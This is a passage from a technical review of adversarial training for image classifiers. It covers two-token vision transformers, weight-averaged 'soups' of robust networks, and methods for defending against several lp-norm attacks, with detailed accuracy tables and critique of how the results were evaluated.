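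Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in the original evidence that clean and attacked images have very different statistics. The earlier comparison had measured clean images in layers with one set of learned parameters and attacked images in layers with another. When both pass through layers with the same parameters, their statistics are almost identical. In a nominal network, attacked images differ from clean ones about as much as images with random noise of the same size do.

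They suggest instead that the network is learning two tasks, accuracy and robustness, and needs a few separate parameters for each. To support this, they gave a network with shared normalization layers two final linear layers, which raised its robust accuracy at ε = 16/255 from 0.48% to 16.50%.

Another remedy keeps all parameters shared. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for giving different outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image. With this penalty, a fully shared network reached 23.60% robust accuracy and 68.86% clean accuracy at ε = 16/255. It was about as robust as the network with two sets of layers in its robust mode, and 7 points more accurate on clean images. But it lacks the two-set network's separate clean mode, which had 94.18% clean accuracy.

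### A token that switches the mode

A ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, called a token. It adds a classification token, whose learned initial value is the same for every image. In each layer, an attention step updates every token with information from the others. Many vision transformers compute the prediction from the final classification token. Rebuffi and colleagues used a version that computes it from the average of the final patch tokens, so the classification token affects the prediction only through its effect on the patch tokens.

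They gave the network two classification tokens, φ_clean and φ_adv, and shared all its other weights, ψ. The training loss, which they call the co-training loss, is

α · L(f(x; ψ ∪ φ_clean), y) + (1 − α) · max over δ ∈ Δ(x) of L(f(x + δ; ψ ∪ φ_adv), y).

Setting α = 1 gives nominal training and α = 0 gives adversarial training. The training attack uses two steps of projected gradient descent at ε = 4/255. After training, the network runs in clean mode with φ_clean or in robust mode with φ_adv.

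Co-training with no separate parameters gave 82.37% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. With two classification tokens and α = 0.5, the clean mode reached 83.56% clean accuracy and the robust mode 49.87% robust accuracy. Using larger sets of separate parameters made little difference. Rebuffi and colleagues tried duplicating the normalization parameters, the position embeddings, or the layer that turns patches into tokens, which has 591,000 parameters. Across these three versions and the two-token version, clean accuracy varied by at most 0.14 points and robust accuracy by at most 0.82 points.

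The fully shared network failed because its training collapsed, so the gap of nearly 50 points does not mean that the second token's 768 numbers hold that much robustness. The shared network's robust accuracy disappeared partway through at every training budget tried except the smallest, ε = 0.5/255. The researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to withstand the short attack used in training but not a stronger one. The same thing happened to the two-token network when they trained it with one-step attacks at the usual step sizes, and smaller steps prevented it. Together with the output penalty that restored robustness in a shared network on CIFAR-10, this suggests that the second token mainly keeps training stable, and the shared network's failure does not show that a single set of weights cannot be robust.

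Clean accuracy was highest at α = 0.4, where the clean mode reached 83.76%, 1.12 points more than nominal training. At the same α, the robust mode reached 52.19% robust accuracy. Against the stronger mixture of attacks it reached 49.55%, compared with 54.15% for pure adversarial training. Lowering α to 0.1 preserved almost all the robustness, with 53.98% accuracy against the stronger attacks, and the clean mode's accuracy was 82.38%, close to that of a nominal network.

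Co-training also gave a smaller transformer higher clean accuracy than nominal training on seven other datasets, including CIFAR-10, as long as the perturbation budget was not too large. When Rebuffi and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the co-trained ImageNet network on five datasets, average accuracy was 88.40%, compared with 87.35% when starting from a nominal network and 87.29% from an adversarially trained one. The choice of initial token changed that average by at most 0.12 points, so the benefit comes almost entirely from the shared weights.

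The network's best clean accuracy and its robust accuracy come from different modes. In clean mode its robust accuracy is 0.02%, and in robust mode its clean accuracy is only 78.25%. Somebody has to choose the mode without knowing at test time whether an image is clean or attacked, a problem that *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out for AdvProp's two sets of layers. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) avoids the choice by using separate layers only in training and running every test image through the layers for attacked images. Rebuffi and colleagues instead average the tokens.

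### Soups of the two tokens

The averaged classifier is

f(x; ψ ∪ (β·φ_clean + (1 − β)·φ_adv)),

where β is the mixing weight of the clean token. Formally, this is a soup of two complete networks. Because both have the same ψ, averaging leaves ψ unchanged, and the two networks' units cannot be in different orders.

The table shows the soups for α = 0.4. The baseline column is the robust accuracy on the straight line between the two modes, at the same clean accuracy as the soup.

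| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Baseline | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (robust mode) | 78.25% | 52.19% | 52.19% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 79.14% | 50.79% | 43.76% | +7.03 |
| 0.3 | 79.74% | 48.88% | 38.08% | +10.80 |
| 0.4 | 80.50% | 44.91% | 30.89% | +14.02 |
| 0.5 | 81.49% | 33.01% | 21.51% | +11.50 |
| 0.6 | 82.38% | 11.65% | 13.09% | −1.44 |
| 0.7 | 83.05% | 2.16% | 6.74% | −4.58 |
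| 0.9 | 83.69% | 0.06% | 0.68% | −0.62 |
| 1 (clean mode) | 83.76% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0 |

Up to β = 0.5, the soups are well above the line. At β = 0.4, the network gains 2.25 points of clean accuracy over the robust mode and loses 7.28 points of robust accuracy, whereas on the line it would lose 21.3 points for the same gain. Robustness then drops quickly, and from β = 0.6 on, choosing a mode at random would work slightly better than averaging.

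A random choice between the modes would match the soup at β = 0.4 only if, on about 34% of all test images, the attacker could fool each mode separately but not both with the same perturbation. The attacker can fool the robust mode on only 48% of images, so this would have to be true of most of them. That seems unlikely when the clean mode is so easy to fool, though the paper did not measure it.

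A bigger concern is that the paper measured the soups' robust accuracy with 40 steps of projected gradient descent. It reports results under the stronger mixture of attacks only for the robust mode, which lost 2.6 points, and an intermediate soup might lose more. The gap between attacks can be large. At ε = 16/255, the fully shared CIFAR-10 network of Zhang and colleagues had 29.86% robust accuracy against ten steps of projected gradient descent and 0.48% against AutoAttack. *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (Eskandar et al.) reports a related problem in networks that adapt to a new task by training a small number of added tokens. Earlier defences for these networks looked robust because they hid useful gradients from the attacker, but attacks designed to get around this succeeded. The two-token network's robust mode shows no sign of this problem, but the 14-point advantage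 at β = 0.4 should be tested with stronger attacks.

The soups also compare well with separately trained networks. At 80.50% clean accuracy, the line between the nominal and the adversarially trained ViT-B/16 gives 20.9% robust accuracy, less than half the soup's. This advantage comes partly from co-training and partly from averaging.

The experiment doesn't compare the averaged classifiers with single networks trained directly for an intermediate balance, for example with a smaller budget or with the output penalty that worked on CIFAR-10. It shows that averaging produces intermediate classifiers with little compute, but not whether they are better than networks trained for that purpose.

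### Accuracy under natural shifts

Rebuffi and colleagues tested the same soups on the ImageNet variants. Here is the half-and-half soup with its straight-line baseline, next to an ensemble that averages the two modes' predicted probabilities equally:

| Test set | Robust mode | Clean mode | Baseline, β = 0.5 | Soup, β = 0.5 | Ensemble, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (clean) | 78.25% | 83.76% | 81.01% | 81.49% | 83.24% |
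| ReaL | 84.73% | 88.52% | 86.63% | 87.18% | 88.39% |
| V2 | 66.04% | 73.53% | 69.79% | 70.21% | 72.88% |
| ImageNet-A | 13.39% | 38.37% | 25.88% | 23.56% | 32.13% |
| ImageNet-C | 56.67% | 69.92% | 63.30% | 64.74% | 69.79% |
| ImageNet-R | 55.23% | 54.43% | 54.83% | 55.64% | 56.65% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 39.62% | 41.15% | 40.39% | 40.70% | 41.28% |
| Conflict Stimuli | 56.48% | 39.77% | 48.13% | 49.14% | 51.41% |
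| Mean | 56.30% | 61.18% | 58.74% | 59.08% | 61.97% |

The soup scores higher than the baseline on every test set except ImageNet-A, where it scores 2.3 points lower. Most of the gains are small. On ImageNet-R, the soup is more accurate than either mode, but it beats the better one by only 0.4 points.

Whether the soup beats the baseline depends a good deal on β. On ImageNet-C the soup is 1.1 points below the baseline at β = 0.2 and 3.3 above it at β = 0.7. On ImageNet-A it is below the baseline up to β = 0.5 and above it from 0.6. Robust accuracy drops over the same middle range, from 44.91% at β = 0.4 to 11.65% at 0.6. The network seems to switch fairly abruptly from one kind of behaviour to the other, so the comparison at a particular β depends partly on where that switch happens.

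The best mixing weight β depends on the shift. It is 0.5 for ImageNet-R, 0.8 for Sketch and 0.9 for ImageNet-C. Robust mode is best for Conflict Stimuli, and clean mode is best for the other four test sets. The highest mean, 61.23%, comes at β = 0.9.

That soup has 0.06% robust accuracy, so the classifier that does best on average under natural shifts has no useful resistance to attacks. Nearly all of its improvement over nominal training comes from co-training, which raises the mean from 55.84% to 61.18% in the clean mode. Mixing in a tenth of the adversarial token adds only 0.05 points. Rebuffi and colleagues chose β = 0.9 by its results on the same test sets, which could easily produce a difference of this size.

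β = 0.5 is more interesting for someone who wants both kinds of robustness. Its mean of 59.08% is more than 3 points above that of nominal training, and its robust accuracy is 33.01% under the weaker attack. At β = 0.4, the mean is 58.06% and robust accuracy is 44.91%.

The paper compares the β = 0.9 soup with three main alternatives. A masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of images before it learns the classes, has a mean of 57.23%. The best ensemble of a nominal and an adversarially trained network has a mean of 58.99%. Pyramid-AT, a form of co-training that uses all the same weights for clean and attacked images, has a mean of 58.86%.

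Pyramid-AT is an informative baseline because it improves accuracy under shift without any separate parameters. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, perturb each image at three scales:

x_adv = clip( x + Σₛ mₛ · clip(δₛ) ).

The outer clip keeps colour values in their normal range, and the inner one limits each δₛ to 6/255. At the finest scale, every pixel has its own perturbation and mₛ = 1. At the other two scales, the pixels in each 16 × 16 or 32 × 32 block share one perturbation per colour channel, and mₛ is 10 or 20 respectively. A 32 × 32 block can therefore change by as much as 120/255. Changing individual pixels by that much could destroy the object, but a uniform change over a block is more like a change of brightness. During training, Herrmann and colleagues also switch off random parts of the network, using the same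 parts for the clean and attacked copies of an image.

Their ViT-B/16 improved from 79.92% to 81.71% on ImageNet and from 38.24% to 47.66% on ImageNet-R. Ordinary pixel perturbations gave 80.42% on ImageNet and 45.39% on ImageNet-R. They state that they were not concerned with robustness to attacks, so they would not have counted a collapse in robust accuracy against their method. These results are therefore compatible with the failure of fully shared co-training to keep any robustness.

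Rebuffi and colleagues used the pyramid attack to train a network with two tokens at α = 0.5. The best soup had a mean of 60.49%, against 60.56% with the plain ℓ∞ attack, so the more elaborate attack seems to have no advantage once the network has two tokens. Separate tokens may matter more than the form of the attack, since the two-token version trained with the pyramid attack was 1.6 points ahead of the fully shared one.

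The pyramid attack also takes a lot of compute because it generates new perturbations for every image. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) learns one set of perturbations for the whole dataset. In one comparison, this cut training time from 36.5 to 26.6 hours and raised accuracy from 73.52% to 74.87%.

### Soup or ensemble

An ensemble of the two modes needs only one stored network but has to run it twice for each image. Rebuffi and colleagues report that it gives better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than the soups. Under natural shifts, the ensemble halfway between the modes (β = 0.5) beats the corresponding soup on all eight test sets, by 8.6 points on ImageNet-A and 5.1 on ImageNet-C.

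The difference is less clear when each method uses its best mixing weight. The best ensemble, at β = 0.7, averages 62.18%, and the best soup averages 61.23%. This lead comes entirely from Conflict Stimuli, where the ensemble scores 49.14% and the soup 40.00%. On the other seven test sets, both average 64.27% and the clean mode alone averages 64.24%, so there is little reason to combine the modes if only accuracy on those seven matters. The second pass is worthwhile when one also wants the robust mode's strengths, such as its accuracy on shapes with misleading textures.

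### Past the ends of the line, and the missing explanation

The mixing weight β can also go slightly beyond the two modes. At β = 1.05, clean accuracy was 83.81%, compared with 83.76% in clean mode. At β = −0.05, robust accuracy was 52.26%, compared with 52.19% in robust mode. Accuracy therefore does not drop sharply just past the ends, but the gains are only 25 and 35 of the 50,000 validation images, too small to justify recommending extrapolation.

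The two tokens are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.14. If they have about the same length, their average is about a quarter shorter than either and points 41 degrees away from both. The network was trained with only the two original tokens, so their average is quite different from anything it was trained with, and there was no obvious reason in advance to expect the shared weights to work well with it.

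Because the tokens point in different directions, Rebuffi and colleagues could also vary the tokens' weights without requiring them to sum to 1. Clean and robust accuracy changed mainly along the line where the weights do sum to 1, which is where the soups lie. The best compromises gave more weight to the adversarial token than to the clean one, which is consistent with the large advantage over the baseline at β = 0.4.

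The first-layer filters learned at α = 0.4 and α = 0.6 contain circle and star patterns that appear in neither a nominal nor an adversarially trained network, so the shared weights do not look like a simple blend of the two. This is some evidence that co-training finds a representation that suits both tasks, and such a representation might explain why the intermediate tokens work.

Rebuffi and colleagues do not claim to have explained this result, and they have no theory of why adding 768 parameters makes such a difference to robustness. Their experiments also do not show that sharing the other parameters makes soups possible, because the soups that worked came from one network trained jointly for both modes, while those that failed came from two networks with different initial weights and no joint training. Croce and colleagues later made soups of whole networks that differ in all their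 weights, so soups do not require networks to share almost all their parameters.

The same β is also used for every image. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest, as future work, choosing the soup automatically for each image. *Trade Off Between Robustness and Accuracy of Vision Transformers* (2023) moves toward this by adding a pair of small modules to each transformer block, one for accuracy and one for robustness, and a gate that combines their features. An attacker can manipulate a gate that depends on the image, so any test of such a network has to attack the gate as well as the classifier.

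## Averaging models robust to different kinds of attack

The soups of the two-token network average only 768 parameters. Croce and colleagues averaged complete networks, all fine-tuned from one adversarially trained checkpoint, and considered several kinds of attack rather than one. An attacker limited by the ℓ∞ norm can change every colour value a little, while one limited by the ℓ1 norm can change a few values a lot. A network trained against one of these attackers often has little resistance to the other.

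*Auto-ART* (2026) reports this gap for ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Their accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower under the worst of several norms than under ℓ∞ attacks alone, and models trained against ℓ∞ were weakest against ℓ1 attacks.

On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues set the budgets at ε∞ = 8/255, ε2 = 128/255 and ε1 = 12. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and the ℓ∞ attacker can change all of them by 8/255. The ℓ1 budget is enough to turn four black pixels white. Spread evenly over the image, the ℓ1 budget changes each value by about 1/255, and the ℓ2 budget by about 2.3/255. On ImageNet they used ε∞ = 4/255, ε2 = 4 and ε1 = 255.

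### One robust start, several short fine-tunings

Let θ∞ be the weights of a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Let θ∞→1 be the weights of the same network after a short adversarial fine-tuning against ℓ1 attacks, and θ∞→nominal its weights after fine-tuning on unperturbed images. The recipe is to train θ∞, fine-tune a copy for each further purpose, and average all the weights:

θ(w) = w·θ∞ + (1 − w)·θ∞→1.

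Here w is the share of the starting network, so w = 1 gives back θ∞.

For CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10, a wide convolutional network, for 200 epochs against one of three norms, then fine-tuned it for 10 epochs against each of the other two. They did this for each starting norm. For ImageNet, they started from a ViT-B/16 or a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞, and fine-tuned the ViT for 1/3, 1 or 3 epochs. The fine-tuning learning rate on ImageNet was a tenth of the original. On CIFAR-10 it peaked at 0.1, the initial rate for full training, so it did not keep the fine-tuned networks especially close to their starting point.

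Croce and Hein (2021) introduced the fine-tuning method in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*. They started with a very large CIFAR-10 network that had 65.6% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and 8.1% against ℓ1 attacks. Three epochs of training against ℓ1 attacks raised its ℓ1 robust accuracy to 70.2%, almost 10 points above the best earlier network, though that network was smaller and had less training data. Its ℓ∞ robust accuracy fell to 33.9%. A short fine-tuning can therefore turn a network robust mainly to one kind of attack into one robust mainly to another.

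The starting network has to be robust already if the fine-tuning is to stay this short. Croce and Hein tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which they fine-tuned to resist all three attacks. The last column is the union accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every one of the attacks:

| Starting network | Fine-tuning | Clean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust to ℓ∞ | none | 83.7% | 7.7% |
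| Robust to ℓ∞ | 3 epochs | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| Robust to ℓ∞ | 15 epochs | 84.6% | 43.2% |
| Nominal | none | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Nominal | 3 epochs | 66.6% | 29.8% |
| Nominal | 15 epochs | 76.0% | 40.0% |

After three epochs, the network that started out nominal is worse in both robustness and clean accuracy, and it has lost 28 points of clean accuracy. After 15 epochs, it has nearly caught up in robustness but is still almost 9 points behind on clean images. These figures are for training against several attacks together, which may be harder than switching to a single one, but Croce and colleagues also say that short fine-tuning from a nominal network does not work well. Longer fine-tuning would help, but it would take more compute and might raise the loss barrier between the two endpoints.

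Turning an adversarially robust model into a nominal one is much easier than the reverse. A few epochs of nominal fine-tuning recover most of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training, and the recipe gets the nominal model for its soup this way.

### Soups of two networks

On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues averaged each starting network with each of its fine-tuned copies, which covers all three pairs of norms in both directions. As the weight w on θ∞ fell from 1 to 0 in the average of θ∞ and θ∞→1, robust accuracy against ℓ∞ fell gradually and robust accuracy against ℓ1 rose. Accuracy did not collapse at intermediate values of w, as it does between separately trained networks. The same held for the ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, including for soups of θ∞→2 and θ∞→1, which are both fine-tuned copies of θ∞.

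The soup of θ∞ and θ∞→nominal directly trades robust accuracy for clean accuracy. From the robust end to the nominal end, clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from about 77% to about 81%, while robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks fell from a little under 60% to around 10%. Three epochs of fine-tuning are too few to reach the 82.64% clean accuracy of a ViT-B/16 trained nominally from scratch, or to remove all of the robustness. Croce and colleagues note in their slides that longer fine-tuning gave better combinations of clean and robust accuracy all along the path.

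On the straight line between those ends, robust accuracy falls by roughly 10 points for each point of clean accuracy gained. The paper shows the soups' scores only in a plot, without this line, so it does not measure how much averaging improves on choosing randomly between the two networks.

### Training one network against several attacks

The usual way to resist several attacks is to train one network against all of them. The simplest method, MAX, runs every attack on each training image and trains on the one that raises the loss most:

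max over p ∈ {∞, 2, 1} of max over δ ∈ Δₚ(x) of L(f(θ, x + δ), y).

AVG instead trains on the perturbed images from all the attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports that both methods can produce unexpected trade-offs in robustness to the different attacks, and that their performance varies with the dataset. It proposes a third method, multi steepest descent (MSD), which runs a single attack that tries a step in each norm at each iteration and keeps the most damaging one. Stochastic adversarial training (SAT) picks one norm at random for each batch of training images.

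Croce and Hein added E-AT, which uses only the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks and picks the one with the higher recent error more often. They compared the methods by fine-tuning the same ℓ∞-robust ResNet-18 for three epochs with each:

| Fine-tuning method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 83.5% | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 |
| AVG | 84.2% | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 479 |
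| MAX | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
| MSD | 82.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

SAT and E-AT take almost no longer per epoch than ordinary adversarial training against ℓ∞, which took 151 seconds. MAX and AVG take about three times as long.

E-AT can leave out the ℓ2 attack for a reason that is easiest to see in a linear classifier. Suppose that the margin by which the right class wins is v·x plus a constant. The most that each attacker can lower it is ε∞‖v‖₁, ε2‖v‖₂ or ε1‖v‖∞ respectively. For any vector v, ‖v‖₂² ≤ ‖v‖₁·‖v‖∞. If ε2 ≤ √(ε1·ε∞), it follows that

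(ε2‖v‖₂)² ≤ (ε∞‖v‖₁)·(ε1‖v‖∞).

The ℓ2 attacker's best result is then no better than the geometric mean of the other two, so it cannot beat both. With the CIFAR-10 budgets, √(ε1·ε∞) is about 0.61, above the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Deep networks are not linear, but Croce and Hein found that the ℓ2 attack was almost never the most damaging during MAX training, and that E-AT gave about as much ℓ2 robustness as training against ℓ2 directly.

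This argument doesn't cover the ImageNet soups. For them, √(ε1·ε∞) is exactly 2, the ℓ2 budget that Croce and Hein used, but Croce and colleagues allowed the ℓ2 attacker a budget of 4, so even a linear classifier that resisted the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks could fail against the ℓ2 attack.

### Soups against joint training

Croce and colleagues compared their two-network soups with networks fine-tuned by MAX and SAT on the same two norms. The jointly trained networks scored about as well as the soups for ℓ2 with ℓ∞ and for ℓ2 with ℓ1, but both MAX and SAT did better than any of the soups for ℓ∞ with ℓ1. The researchers take this as a hint that robustness to two attacks is harder to preserve the more the attacks differ. MAX also tended to produce more robustness to the harder attack of each pair and less to the other, since it trains only on the more damaging one.

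For three attacks on CIFAR-10, they averaged a robust network with its two fine-tuned copies, using mixing weights in steps of 0.2, which gives 21 combinations for each starting network. The scores again changed smoothly, whichever norm the starting network had been trained against. The soups with the best union accuracy combined only the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 networks, which fits the argument for E-AT. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 soups and ViT-B/16 soups showed a similar pattern with one epoch of fine-tuning.

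The best soup had 42.0% union accuracy, compared with 47.2% for MAX, even though the soup had the advantage of being selected from several candidates. The three-network soups were evaluated on 1,000 test images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 5.2-point gap is unlikely to be chance.

Croce and colleagues call the soups competitive, which seems generous here. E-AT brought Croce and Hein's much smaller ResNet-18 to 42.2% in three epochs, with practically the same budgets. A soup of θ∞ and θ∞→1 also needs a fine-tuning run, and each epoch of that run takes about as much compute as an epoch of E-AT. Someone who wants a single network with the best possible resistance to all three attacks is therefore better off training it for that purpose.

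Soups are more attractive when the right balance is not known in advance or is likely to change. With SAT, one could shift the balance by sampling one norm more often than another, but each setting would need another training run. With a soup, one trains the ingredients once and then only has to evaluate different mixing weights. Croce and colleagues add that one can handle a new kind of attack later by fine-tuning just one more copy and adding it to the mix.

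The best soup also beats both of its ingredients on union accuracy, so averaging the weights does better than linear interpolation between their accuracies would. θ∞ fails mainly against ℓ1 attacks and θ∞→1 mainly against ℓ∞ attacks, while the averaged network resists both on more images than either ingredient does.

Beating the straight line does not prove that the soup beats a random choice between the two networks. The random choice also beats the line when perturbations that fool one network tend not to fool the other, which is likely for two specialists with different weaknesses. The straight-line baseline is therefore a weaker test here than it is for a nominal and a robust network. Croce and colleagues did not measure the random choice.

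### Soups that beat the specialist

In some cases a soup was more robust to an attack than the network trained against it. On CIFAR-10 this happened when ℓ2 was paired with either of the other norms, and some soups of three networks had higher ℓ2 accuracy than θ∞→2. The linear argument suggests that this is because resistance to both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks also gives some resistance to ℓ2 attacks.

More surprisingly, averaging could also improve on θ∞ itself. Croce and colleagues averaged θ∞ with θ∞→2 and measured robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks alone. On CIFAR-10 the best soup was at w = 0.9, so giving the network fine-tuned for ℓ2 robustness a tenth of the weight in the average produced a model more robust to ℓ∞ attacks than θ∞.

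On ImageNet the best soup had w above 1. This is an extrapolation, which can be written as

θ(w) = θ∞ − (w − 1)·(θ∞→2 − θ∞).

The last bracket is the task vector of the ℓ2 fine-tuning, the change it made to the weights. Setting w above 1 moves θ∞ a short way in the opposite direction, away from the ℓ2 specialist. Croce and colleagues conclude that soups should not be limited to mixing weights between 0 and 1.

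However, the ImageNet gain is very small. All the plotted scores, for w from 0.95 to 1.3, lie within roughly half a point of each other. Half a point is 25 of the 5,000 test images, and the best w was found on those same images. Trying values slightly above 1 is reasonable, but this result alone is not a strong reason to expect an improvement.

The CIFAR-10 gain may have little to do with combining two kinds of robustness. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that averaging the weights from different stages of a single adversarial training run gives "sizeable improvements in robustness". A soup at w = 0.9 could benefit similarly, since θ∞→2 is in a sense a later stage of the run that produced θ∞. This explanation would also fit the lack of improvement below w = 1 on ImageNet, where the ViT's training already kept a running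 average of its weights. One could test it by fine-tuning θ∞ for ten more epochs against ℓ∞ and averaging θ∞ with the result. If the gain were the same, the second kind of robustness would not be contributing to it. The paper does not report such a test.

### How to attack a soup

A soup is deterministic and does not route different images to different ingredients. An attacker who knows the weights can therefore compute gradients through it directly and use any standard attack. Attacks made for one of the ingredients would be a weaker test because they would not target the soup's own weaknesses.

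Croce and colleagues used 40 steps of AutoPGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. For ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, it maximized a loss called the difference-of-logits ratio, which is the gap between the right class's score and the highest other score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so a network cannot weaken the attack just by producing very large scores. For ℓ1 attacks, they used the cross-entropy loss.

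They tested the three-network soups on CIFAR-10 with a stronger attack, using 100 steps and five random restarts. In these tests, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks used a version of the loss that targets particular wrong classes.

Weak attacks can distort comparisons in this area. The original MSD network had a reported union accuracy of 47.0%, but Croce and Hein measured 41.4% for the same network with AutoPGD. They also cite earlier evidence that AutoPGD measures the robustness of adversarially trained networks accurately without the other attacks in the AutoAttack suite.

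A soup is a slightly different case, since nobody trained the averaged weights against any attack. There is no particular reason to suspect that averaging hides useful gradients, and the longer attack with restarts gives some reassurance. But AutoPGD relies on gradients, so the test would be more convincing if it included an attack that uses only the network's outputs, such as the one in AutoAttack.

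### Trained paths and routed experts

Some later work also combines specialists but trains the combination. In *Robust Mode Connectivity-Oriented Adversarial Defense*, an earlier version of *Bridging Models to Defend*, Wang, Li and Liu (2023) fitted a curve between a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks and one trained separately against ℓ2 attacks. When they fitted it on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, the networks along it had low robustness to both attacks. After 50 epochs of fitting on attacked images instead, the best network on the curve had 48.19% accuracy under the worse of the two attacks, compared with 45.92% for MSD. Repeating the process with all three norms gave a union accuracy of 41.47%, or 42.03% with a quicker variant, compared with 38.35% for MSD.

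In *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks*, Wang, Li and Hero (2024) used nearly the same starting point as the soups for their method, efficient robust mode connectivity (ERMC). They trained a network against ℓ∞ attacks and fine-tuned a copy against ℓ1 attacks for 10 epochs. They then fitted a curve between the two networks for another 50 epochs, training on whichever attack did more damage. The best single network on the curve had 41.94% union accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.08% for E-AT. An ensemble of five networks from the curve reached 51.41%, but needs five forward passes per image.

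These numbers are close to the soup's 42.0%, but the experiments differ too much to rank the methods. Both papers used a different architecture from the soup's, an ℓ2 budget of 1 instead of about 0.5, and basic projected gradient descent for the union score. Their baseline also contains an error, since both list a network trained against ℓ∞ with 21.85% union accuracy but only 16.61% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks. A network's union accuracy cannot exceed its accuracy under any one of the attacks, as *S2O* (2026) notes. Small differences in these tables therefore call for some caution.

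The newest of these methods, *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), chooses some of the network's weights separately for each image. Zhang and Wang trained a curve between an ℓ1 and an ℓ∞ specialist and took four networks from it, one for clean images and one for each of three norms. They kept all four versions of the three layers most sensitive to attacks and shared the rest. In each of those three layers, a small router sends each image to one of the four versions. The combined network is then trained further so that its parts work together. Union accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 18.23%, compared with 15.86% for ERMC and 15.21% for MSD. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it was 39.65%, compared with 37.52% for ERMC and 35.84% for MSD. They did not compare their method with soups.

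The router gives the attacker an additional target. Zhang and Wang designed an ℓ∞ attack that steers images to the ℓ1 expert and makes that expert misclassify them. In their loosest setting, which admits the most specialized experts, accuracy on the ImageNet subset was 47.53% under the standard ℓ∞ attack and 15.67% under their attack. With a stricter choice of experts, the accuracies were 41.96% and 38.18%, and they recommend that setting because the gap is smaller.

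On CIFAR-100, the recommended setting had 14.58% accuracy under the steering attack. If this is the accuracy of the whole network, its true union accuracy is at most 14.58%, which is lower than both ERMC and MSD. The reported advantage on that dataset would then come from using too weak an attack. A soup has no router to exploit, so a standard attack tests it more fairly.

Methods that train a single network against several attacks have also continued to improve. *S2O* adds a penalty based on weight statistics to one such method and reports the best union accuracy to date on CIFAR-10 for two sets of budgets. Soups would need to be compared with these methods as well as with MAX, which they already trail.

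Better mixing weights could improve soups. Croce and colleagues chose theirs from a fixed grid and suggested learning them instead. *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* (2024) does this for networks tuned with different adversarial training methods. It freezes the networks and adjusts only the mixing weights, using a few training images and attacked versions of them, to balance clean and robust accuracy. Each network can have a single mixing weight or one per layer. Per-layer weights allow combinations that no grid over whole networks contains, but learning them requires labelled images and an attack to optimize against, so the result is again tied to a balance chosen in advance.

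## Soups chosen for each kind of natural shift

Mixing weights can also be fitted to images without adversarial perturbations. Croce and colleagues combined four ViT-B/16 networks and chose the proportions for each ImageNet variant using a small set of its labelled images. Three of the networks were θ∞, θ∞→2 and θ∞→1, which resist ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks respectively. The fourth was θ∞→nominal, which they fine-tuned for 100 epochs to raise its clean accuracy slightly. That is a third of a full training run, so it takes much more compute than the short fine-tunings described above.

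Since the mixing weights sum to 1, every soup of the four can be written as the common starting network plus a multiple of each task vector:

θ(w) = θ∞ + w₂(θ∞→2 − θ∞) + w₁(θ∞→1 − θ∞) + wₙ(θ∞→nominal − θ∞).

The four weights sum to 1, so choosing three of them fixes the weight of θ∞. Croce and colleagues tried all combinations with weights between −0.4 and 1.4 in steps of 0.2, which they count as 460 soups. Only 56 of these have no negative weight, so almost nine in ten are extrapolations. For each test set, they measured the accuracy of every soup on 1,000 random labelled images, or on all 1,280 images of Conflict Stimuli, and kept the most accurate soup.

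### One soup for all eight test sets

They first looked for a single soup with the highest average accuracy over all eight selection sets. Here it is next to AdvProp, the network with separate normalization layers for attacked images, and an ensemble that averages the outputs of the soup's four ingredients:

| Test set | AdvProp | Four-network ensemble | Single soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (clean) | 83.39% | 81.31% | 82.49% |
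| ReaL | 88.06% | 86.97% | 87.85% |
| V2 | 73.17% | 70.21% | 71.99% |
| ImageNet-A | 34.81% | 23.13% | 34.31% |
| ImageNet-C | 70.39% | 68.17% | 66.82% |
| ImageNet-R | 53.04% | 54.82% | 53.84% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 39.25% | 39.51% | 39.84% |
| Conflict Stimuli | 38.98% | 56.02% | 38.52% |
| Mean | 60.14% | 60.02% | 59.46% |

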